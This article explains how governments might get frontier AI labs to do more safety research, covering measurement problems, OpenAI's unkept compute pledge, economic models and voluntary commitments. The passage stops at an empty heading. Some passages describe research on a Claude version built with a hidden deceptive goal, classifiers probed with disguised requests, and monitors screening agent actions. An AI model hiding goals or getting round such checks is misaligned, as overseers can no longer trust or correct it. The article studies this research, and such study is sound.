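# How governments can get frontier AI companies to do more safety research

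## What is safety research at a frontier lab, and how much is done?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of this research. Much of the rest happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, because they have the models, the computers and many of the specialists. These companies decide how much of it to do. Governments can push them to do more through means such as political pressure, disclosure laws, public ratings, grants and legal requirements. It is hard to find out how much safety research a company does now, which makes it hard to judge whether any of these measures work.

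A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a dataset from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, includes five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI.

### The main kinds of safety research

Alignment research is about getting a model to do what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes an example. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to build a version of the company's model Claude that would deceive its users. It would have an open goal, to answer helpfully, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then put the model through standard training and see whether the hidden goal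 survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that simple deception might vanish in training because it is inefficient. Hubinger worried that if it did vanish, the team might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Either result would have taught them something about which methods work.

Other alignment work is more mathematical. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and funds research. Its alignment team studies "debate", a training game between AI systems in which honesty should be the winning strategy. A known problem is that a dishonest player can quickly produce a tangled argument that an honest player would need exponentially longer to refute. The team organises such problems around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It treats each gap in a safety case as a research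 problem.

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, the numbers that pass through its network as it forms an answer. A model may behave well in every test but badly on some rare input that no tester thought of. A researcher might look inside the network for traces of such a trigger without first guessing the input. UK AISI treats finding these "bad contexts" as a goal that interpretability could help with, even without decoding the whole network.

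Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone do great damage. In a typical experiment, two groups of people attempt the same planning task in biology, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, and researchers compare how far each group gets. Safeguards research studies the protections around a model. A common one is a classifier, a second model that reads each request and blocks requests for help with, say, a biological weapon. Researchers send the classifier disguised requests, see which get through, and design a better classifier.

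### Research, operations and compliance

Safety research here means work that produces new knowledge or methods. Safety operations means running existing protections, such as monitoring, security and incident response. Anthropic's systems show how large safety operations have become. In August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

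Building that monitor took research, but running it is daily work that uses computing and staff, and on most days people learn nothing new from it. Similarly, developing a new test for bioweapons knowledge is research, while running an old test for the twentieth time, on a new model, is closer to a routine inspection.

Operations are still no less important than research. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 risk report. More research would not have fixed this, because the filters already existed and nobody had switched them on.

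A third activity is compliance, which means following the procedures and producing the documents that a law or public promise requires. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at set levels of risk. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, on the page where it tracks its voluntary commitments. Such documents may draw on real research, but a lab can also write them from tests it was running anyway. A law could therefore create a lot of compliance work without leading to any more research.

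### How a lab shares out people and computing

A safety team inside a lab needs permission to use computing power as well as a budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI's leadership set each team's computing allowance and reassessed it every quarter. Between reassessments, a team could ask senior executives for "flex" compute, which is extra time on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. In early 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little to validate an idea. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term foundational research still took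 most of the company's computing and investment. The complaints came largely from video, image and other research teams, so they are evidence of how OpenAI allocates computing power but only indirect evidence of how safety teams fare.

Computing power is the scarce input even at companies with a lot of money, because labs have to book chips and data centres years ahead and customers want the capacity as soon as it arrives. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi, which takes the figures from the company's share prospectus. Epoch AI's May 2026 summary, *Our latest work*, estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An alignment experiment on a large model uses the same chips that a lab needs for training runs and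 paying customers.

The shortage of computing can ease over time, because a lab can outbid other users for more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five big labs together probably used under half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using around 10% to 15%. But a lab can't get more by next month, and within any quarter, safety research uses GPU time that other teams wanted. Money is the resource a rich lab lacks least, and it is what a public body offers when it funds the lab's safety research.

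### Money, and an invented lab

There are four obvious ways to measure how much safety research a lab does: count the money, the staff, the computing or the publications.

Safety research is hard to measure by spending because it is unclear which activities to include. A hypothetical lab with a yearly budget of $10 billion might spend $0.2 billion on alignment research, $0.1 billion on testing models for dangerous capabilities, $1.5 billion on monitoring, and $0.7 billion on training that makes the model both safer and more useful.

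| What counts as safety | Sum | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $0.2bn | 2% |
| Alignment research and testing | $0.3bn | 3% |
| The above and monitoring | $1.8bn | 18% |
| The above and training that serves both ends | $2.5bn | 25% |

The lab could honestly report any of the four percentages. If a minister demanded that it spend 15% on safety, it would not have to spend any more if monitoring counts, but would have to increase its safety spending fivefold if monitoring does not. Proposals that a third of R&D budgets should go to safety have no clear meaning until they define what counts as safety spending.

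The broad measure can also rise while research's share of the budget falls. If the lab's customers double and its monitoring bill doubles with them, to $3 billion, while its other spending stays the same, the budget grows to $11.5 billion. Alignment, testing and monitoring together rise from 18% of the budget to nearly 29%, while research proper falls from 3% to 2.6%. The reported share also depends on the denominator. If $4 billion of the original $10 billion went on serving customers and the lab excluded it, the same $0.3 billion of research would be 5% of the remaining $6 billion.

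### Dual-purpose training and safetywashing

The $0.7 billion is hard to classify because it covers work that serves both safety and commercial ends. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the lab trains the main model to satisfy them. The method makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users or help with a crime, and it also makes the chatbot a product people will pay for. The lab would have wanted both effects, so asking which was the real purpose is not very useful.

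Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work. Methods that serve both purposes make this easy. It need not involve lying, because a team that wants computing power when safety is in favour will describe its project as safety work and may well believe the description.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw a line between safety and capabilities work that would hold even if companies reframed their work to get around it. They wanted a rule for slowing AI progress by capping the computing used for capabilities, rather than for increasing safety research, but the difficulty is the same. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to match what improves capabilities, so they class doubtful work as capabilities. If a government used the rule to measure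 safety research, a lab would get no credit for some useful safety work.

### Staff

Headcount is hard to fake, but it still depends on how safety work is defined. An engineer who keeps the monitors running and a researcher who studies deception may both have "safety" in their job titles. Headcount also doesn't show whether researchers have the resources to do their work. At OpenAI, a team of about 25, described below, says it could not get the chips it needed.

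AI systems are making headcount and budget worse guides to how much safety research a lab does. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude ran a safety research project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses and testing them. They took a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task set, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This was Anthropic's own demonstration on a single task, which presumably had a clear score to aim at, and most alignment problems have no such score. Still, if a fair part of safety research comes to be done this way, a lab could do much more of it with no visible change in its staff.

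### Computing

Teams in a lab compete for computing, so how the lab allocates it shows its priorities better than its payroll does. The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

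This figure covers one week at one company and is the company's own count. It is a share of research computing, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing must be smaller. But Anthropic called the figure conservative, because it had counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. A measure of computing also barely captures work such as a theorist's on the debate problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's point that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips.

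News reports can quickly distort even a careful figure. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is part of operations, so this description would mislead a reader who wants to know how much went to research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more reliable measure. The company would log every job on its chips, including the owner, code and data, and a mix of AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check all of this. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it helps safety more, which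 is a stricter rule than Anthropic's appears to be. They think auditing with extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company made serious attempts to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to verify a slowdown. But if the error is 6% of a lab's total computing, it is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported.

### Publications

Outsiders can count the papers a lab publishes, but the count misses work that the lab keeps private for commercial or security reasons, and it gives a paper that adds little the same weight as a discovery. Much of what labs publish about safety is also in a form that nobody else can check.

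In most machine learning research, the more important a result is, the stronger the expectation that others can rerun it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) finds the reverse for frontier safety claims and calls this an "evidential inversion". (NeurIPS is one of the field's main conferences.) A lab may state that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts but withhold the prompts. It may also state that an outside team found no dangerous help with biological weapons "above threshold", without publishing the protocol or the reason for choosing that threshold.

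Their clearest example is a release where the developer was unusually open. In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and UK AISI and another British institute evaluated the model independently. But key parts of the risk report were redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims. Reviewers with special access face a similar problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examined a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. The Next Web reports that by August, Anthropic had downgraded the safety verdict it gave itself in February.

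Vishwarupe and his co-authors are arguing a position, and they rated how reproducible each kind of claim is by judgment, not by counting papers. They accept that some secrecy is justified, since posting a full set of test questions about biological weapons online would be dangerous. They propose that a confidential panel examine what the public cannot, and that the lab make a weaker claim where even that is impossible. Secrecy also makes it hard to measure safety effort from publications, because readers often have to trust the lab about how much research is behind a paper.

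### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 one company, OpenAI, did commit a specific share of its computing power to safety research. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

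OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total rose tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The phrase "over the next four years" left the timing open. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody ever said whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth.

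On any of these readings, the team got less computing than it was promised, according to his half-dozen sources. Its computing came from the ordinary quarterly budget and never approached 20% of the July 2023 total. Leadership routinely refused its requests for flex compute. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and played no part in directing the team after Altman returned. The sources said the team thereby lost the one person with the standing to win arguments about computing. Another source thought the problem had existed from the start.

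In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person) had left by August.

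The claim that OpenAI under-delivered seems well supported, although Kahn's sources were anonymous, several because they feared losing their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources agreed with one another on the main point, Leike said much the same under his own name, and a separate account from one team member, which OODA Loop relayed, also describes OpenAI refusing requests for a fraction of the promised amount. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary does not give the base for that percentage, which by then could have been several different things. Nobody outside the company can calculate the size of the shortfall, because the pledge came with no method of counting, no schedule and no one to check it.

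### What company filings state

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus, and false statements in it carry legal liability. A prospectus would therefore be a good place to look for a firm figure on safety spending. Anthropic filed a draft confidentially in June 2026 but did not disclose in it how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' review of the draft. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for finite computing, money and skilled researchers.

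The omission is documented for the draft filing. The public version, which followed on 26 October, allows a rough upper estimate of spending on safety computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If all of it had gone to AI research, and safety's 6% share in the July sample week had held for the whole half-year, safety computing would have cost about $540 million. Much of the money went to running Claude for customers, so the true figure is lower, perhaps much lower. The estimate excludes salaries. The only earmarked sum that might be mistaken for safety spending is a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on economies and society, mentioned in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

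Less information is available about OpenAI. A journalist made its audited 2025 accounts public, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports the headline figures of $34 billion in costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. These figures don't separate out safety spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies whose accounts cover far larger businesses.

### Additional research

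Even if a government could solve these problems and measure a lab's safety research budget exactly, it would still not know whether its policy had worked. The government wants additional research, meaning research that the lab would not have done without the policy.

A year after a new law takes effect, the invented lab's spending on alignment research has risen from $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion. The government claims a 50% increase, but the lab's whole budget has also grown by 50%, from $10 billion to $15 billion, so alignment still gets 2%. You can't tell from the accounts how much the law added, because that depends on what the lab would have spent without it. If the lab would have kept the share at 2% anyway, the law added nothing. If it would have cut the share to 1%, the law added $0.15 billion.

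Labs also have their own reasons to do some safety research. A model that deceives its users or helps criminals is a bad product and a legal risk, and many of the staff joined because they care about the problem. When labs moved people and computing to safety in 2026, they were responding to accidents, critics, customers and governments at about the same time. More safety research at a lab can also mean less elsewhere. A lab that hires ten alignment researchers away from universities may give them better tools, but it does not add ten researchers to the field.

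Regular measurements from before and after a policy would help show its effect, as would a comparable lab that the policy did not reach. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of metrics, partly to learn whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. No regular series of measurements exists for the years in which governments first tried most of their measures. The evidence from that period is more modest and consists mostly of cases in which nobody was doing a piece of research, a government measure called for it or made it possible, and someone in a position to know says the measure led to the research.

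## Why would a company do too little safety research?

There are three economic reasons to expect AI companies to do too little safety research if governments don't intervene. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, rivals can use a company's safety findings without paying for them, and a careful company may fall behind its competitors. "Too little" means less than would be worth the cost to everyone affected, so a company could spend a lot on safety research and still do too little. Some executives reply that the market already rewards safe products, and they are partly right.

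### Harm that falls on others

A hypothetical AI company faces one possible accident, which would do $100 billion of damage. The company would bear 5% of that, or $5 billion, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. The chance of the accident is 2% if the company does no safety research, 1% if it spends $200 million on it and 0.5% if it spends $1 billion. The expected cost is the research spending plus the chance of an accident times the damage.

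| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $100m | $2bn |
| $200m | 1% | $250m | $1.2bn |
| $1bn | 0.5% | $1.025bn | $1.5bn |

The company does best by spending nothing on safety research, while society does best if the company spends $200 million. Spending that much halves the risk, which saves society $1 billion in expected damage but saves the company only $50 million. Spending $1 billion would be too much even for society, because the extra $800 million would prevent only another $500 million of expected damage.

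A government could add a $20 billion penalty after an accident, which would raise the company's potential loss to $25 billion. Its expected costs would then be $500 million if it spent nothing on safety research, $450 million if it spent $200 million, and $1.125 billion if it spent $1 billion, so it would spend $200 million. If the penalty were below $15 billion, the company would still spend nothing.

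The company also has to be able to pay the penalty. If it would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, it can ignore any loss beyond that, and spending nothing on research is again cheapest, with an expected cost of $200 million against $300 million with the research. The company also has to believe the risk is real. If it sincerely puts the chance of an accident at 0.2% and thinks research would halve that chance, it would spend nothing even with the penalty.

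Real companies may bear much less than 5% of some harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. In one of its examples, people use an AI system to make intimate images of someone without consent, and the victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

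### Findings that rivals use for free

Now suppose there are five such companies, and a finding that would halve the risk at all of them costs $200 million. Society would save $5 billion in expected damage. Each company would save $50 million, so none would pay for the research alone. Together they would save $250 million, so they would all gain by paying $40 million each. But each would gain even more if the other four paid, so without an agreement they may all wait for the others to pay.

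*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research has the features that usually lead companies to underinvest. Economists find that intangible assets, such as algorithms, benefit other firms more often than other assets do, and safety research is mostly intangible. Exploratory research also has large upfront costs. These are the standard reasons for public research grants. The paper describes the resulting shortage of exploratory safety research as something to "strongly suspect", and does not measure it.

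We should expect labs to neglect general safety methods more than fixes for their own products, because rivals benefit more from general methods. For example, a general method for detecting deception could help every lab, while a filter that a lab has tuned to its own model is of little use to a rival. A lab does have some reason to give findings away, since an accident at a rival could bring public anger and new restrictions on the whole industry.

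### Races

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026). The remark is partly advertising, because he was also claiming that Anthropic does more on safety than its competitors, but the pressure he described follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose the invented company's $200 million research programme delays a new model, and a rival takes customers worth $500 million in profit. The programme now costs the company $700 million. Even with the $20 billion penalty, the company's expected cost is $950 million if it does the research and $500 million if it doesn't. Society loses much less than $500 million from the delay, because most of that profit goes to the rival. If a rule delayed every lab equally, the company would keep most of its customers, and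 the penalty could again give it a financial reason to do the research. A rule in one country can't fully equalise the delay, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments face a similar trade-off if they think other countries aren't taking comparable measures.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

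A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety a little raises its chance of winning, which matters more to it the more it dislikes losing to a rival. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. When nobody knows any team's capability, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. No team then gains by changing its own level while the others keep theirs.

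The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, although extra teams lower the risk in some cases with private information. Less enmity always helps. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a newer finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

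In the 2013 model, teams take risks even though a disaster would be equally bad for all of them. This result assumes that only the winner gets a prize and that safety work always slows a team down. The conflict between safety and speed is weaker if safety research also makes an AI model more useful, as training on human feedback does.

A later model suggests that secrecy about labs' progress can be harmful, although the table also seems to favour it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In the arrangement it studies, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of the current state of safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises what appears to be the same model, which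 it credits to Fudenberg and Koh. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't respond to progress it can't see. Information about rivals can therefore reduce the danger if firms use it to keep to a common pace, though it can increase the danger if they use it only to compete.

In that model, safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player race model, makes a similar assumption and leaves firms' choice of safety investment to companion work. Such models can suggest when a company would slow down, but they can't predict how much safety research it would fund.

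### The case that the market already rewards safety

Anthropic's founders have argued for years that safety attracts customers. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of the company's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that no customer asks for a less safe product, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. A Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales".

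This could change the invented company's choice. Suppose that visible safety work costing $200 million brings in extra sales worth $160 million after the cost of serving the new customers. The company's expected cost falls from $250 million to $90 million, which is less than the $100 million it faces if it does nothing. It would then spend the $200 million even with no penalty for doing nothing, but not if the extra sales were worth less than $150 million.

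But customers pay for what they can see. If a $20 million publicity programme impressed them as much as the real research but left the risk at 2%, the company would come out $40 million ahead, so it would prefer the publicity. Customers also pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A bank has reason to want a chatbot that doesn't invent facts, but it gains little from research that makes the same model less useful to a terrorist.

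Staff can reward safety too, by joining careful labs and leaving careless ones. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 presumably hurt the company, but the risk of losing staff had not been enough to make it give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Investors might reward a lab for avoiding expensive accidents, although Anthropic told its investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

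Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. They could charge a careful lab less or fund research themselves. But if one insurer pays for a useful finding, rival insurers may benefit from it, just as rival labs may benefit from a lab's research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers making labs buy cover from a mutual, which is an insurer they own together, or from an association of insurers. This would in effect force the members to share the cost of safety research, so a government would have to require it.

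The market argument seems right about reliability and other qualities customers notice, but it is much weaker for rare disasters that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

### When labs sell to other businesses

Labs sell much of their AI to businesses that build it into their own products, and either side can work on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how the two sides divide that work. In this setup, one provider sells access to a language model to at least two competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

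The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much extra safety training to do. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every firm but fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data.

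Only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. However, the provider pays the full cost of its safety work, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription and do some safety training of their own, the provider captures half the gain, and the effective value of its data grows with the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider then invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately.

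The provider may underinvest in safety, but not necessarily. A downstream firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would suit the industry as a whole. Competition can also make them willing to pay the provider more for safety.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment. A standard for finished products changes nothing if the firms that make them already meet it. A stricter one raises total investment, and the model provider does at least as much safety work as before. A standard for the provider's model may lead the firms to cut their own safety work, but not by enough to lower the total. A standard that is too strict can make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

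Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't always increase its investment in safety. If the government only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider invests the same amount and charges higher fees to cover its risk. New liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most of the costs that the liability adds. Otherwise, those costs reduce profits and may reduce investment.

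Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, that become less common with more training data. The exclusion matters a lot for safety research at frontier labs, because a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer of these errors but has little reason to pay for research into whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The investment Tsoy studies is also mostly in more data and training with known methods, so we can learn little from the analysis about spending on new ones.

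### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak minimum standards can make AI less safe. In their basic model, a general-purpose developer brings a product to some level of safety, and one specialist firm then adds more. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

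With all costs and revenues set to 1 and an equal split, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a government then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can now do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. This raises the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.2 and lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

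A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. If the government requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome before the rule, but neither could rely on the other to keep a deal. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

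Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The downstream firm's behaviour is also important. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated downstream firm adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the developer provides, so the product is less safe when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms that do their own safety work bring the product up to a level they have chosen, making up for any shortfall by the developer. Neither paper tests which assumption is closer to how real businesses behave. A government that doesn't know could avoid the problem by requiring more than the current level of safety from both the developer and downstream firms. Both models also assume that safer products are more profitable to sell, so neither helps much with harms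 that buyers don't care about.

### Paying private regulators to find better tests

A government could also pay outsiders to check the labs. In a "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators. These regulators compete to show whether the companies meet the targets. They would need better ways of testing AI, so the right payments could produce safety research outside the labs.

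*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how to pay regulators. It starts from a race in which companies that skip safety move faster. The related model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) has the same problem, because a team that ignores safety can always beat a careful one to the prize. In the 2023 model, regulators first decide whether to invest in good tests, and companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. In the main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while a regulator without them catches none.

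Paying regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch does not keep companies safe. Companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

The paper recommends paying every regulator 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. A good regulator then keeps 0.2 units if companies respond to it, while a poor one gets nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good tests. In simulations where companies and regulators copied their more successful peers, many, but not all, regulators became good.

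How well private regulation works depends on whether companies can tell a good regulator from a poor one, and whether the government discovers failures that the regulator missed. The government therefore still needs its own experts. In the model, a government inspector with equally good tests deterred more unsafe behaviour than private regulators did, but it also slowed companies down when the benefits of speed outweighed the risk. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing where tests would not change what companies did.

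Whether such a scheme is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. For large language models, Bova and colleagues used an illustrative guess of a 50% average risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety. They found that the scheme would mainly slow down useful work even at this high risk, because in the basic version of their model a disaster harms only the company that causes it. The scheme did much better when they added harm to outsiders, for example equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early.

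## Do promises made under government pressure work?

Governments have relied less on schemes like that than on asking AI companies for promises, with four main attempts between 2023 and 2026. Companies at least partly kept many of their promises about testing and publishing. The promises about research were so loose that a company could keep them without doing any more research than before, and the latest set of promises doesn't seem to include any about research.

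### Pressure without a law

A government with no law to enforce can still publicly ask companies to make promises. Reporters list the companies that agreed, so customers, staff and politicians can see which ones refused. Officials usually add that legislation may follow, and a company may prefer a promise it helped write over a law written without it.

Suppose a law would cost a company $300 million, and refusing to make a promise would raise the chance of that law from 20% to 40%. Refusing then costs the company $60 million on average. If keeping the promise costs $40 million, the company is better off keeping it than refusing to make it. But if a company that breaks its promise has a one in four chance of getting caught, and getting caught does as much damage as refusing, breaking the promise costs only $15 million on average.

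Pressure can therefore get a company to sign a promise more easily than it can get the company to do the promised work. Pressure also depends on the law being likely. If officials have made it clear that they don't want a law, and refusing to sign would raise its chance by only two percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of $6 million, and the company has little reason to promise anything expensive.

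### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "an important first step". In September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Officials were by then preparing an executive order.

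The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect the models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-made images and sound. They also promised to publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The main sentence on research begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research". It then lists privacy, child protection and managing risks, but includes no amount, deadline or named project. The commitment on testing is much more specific, because it lists dangers that testers must give significant attention to, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

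The best candidate for research that companies would not otherwise have funded came from their promise to help outsiders find flaws. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on frontier models. The forum described the fund as part of fulfilling that promise. Its members had an interest in saying they had kept their promise, some of the money came from philanthropists, and the sum was tiny for companies of their size. Still, the people paying for the research gave a government request as a reason.

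### How well the companies kept those commitments

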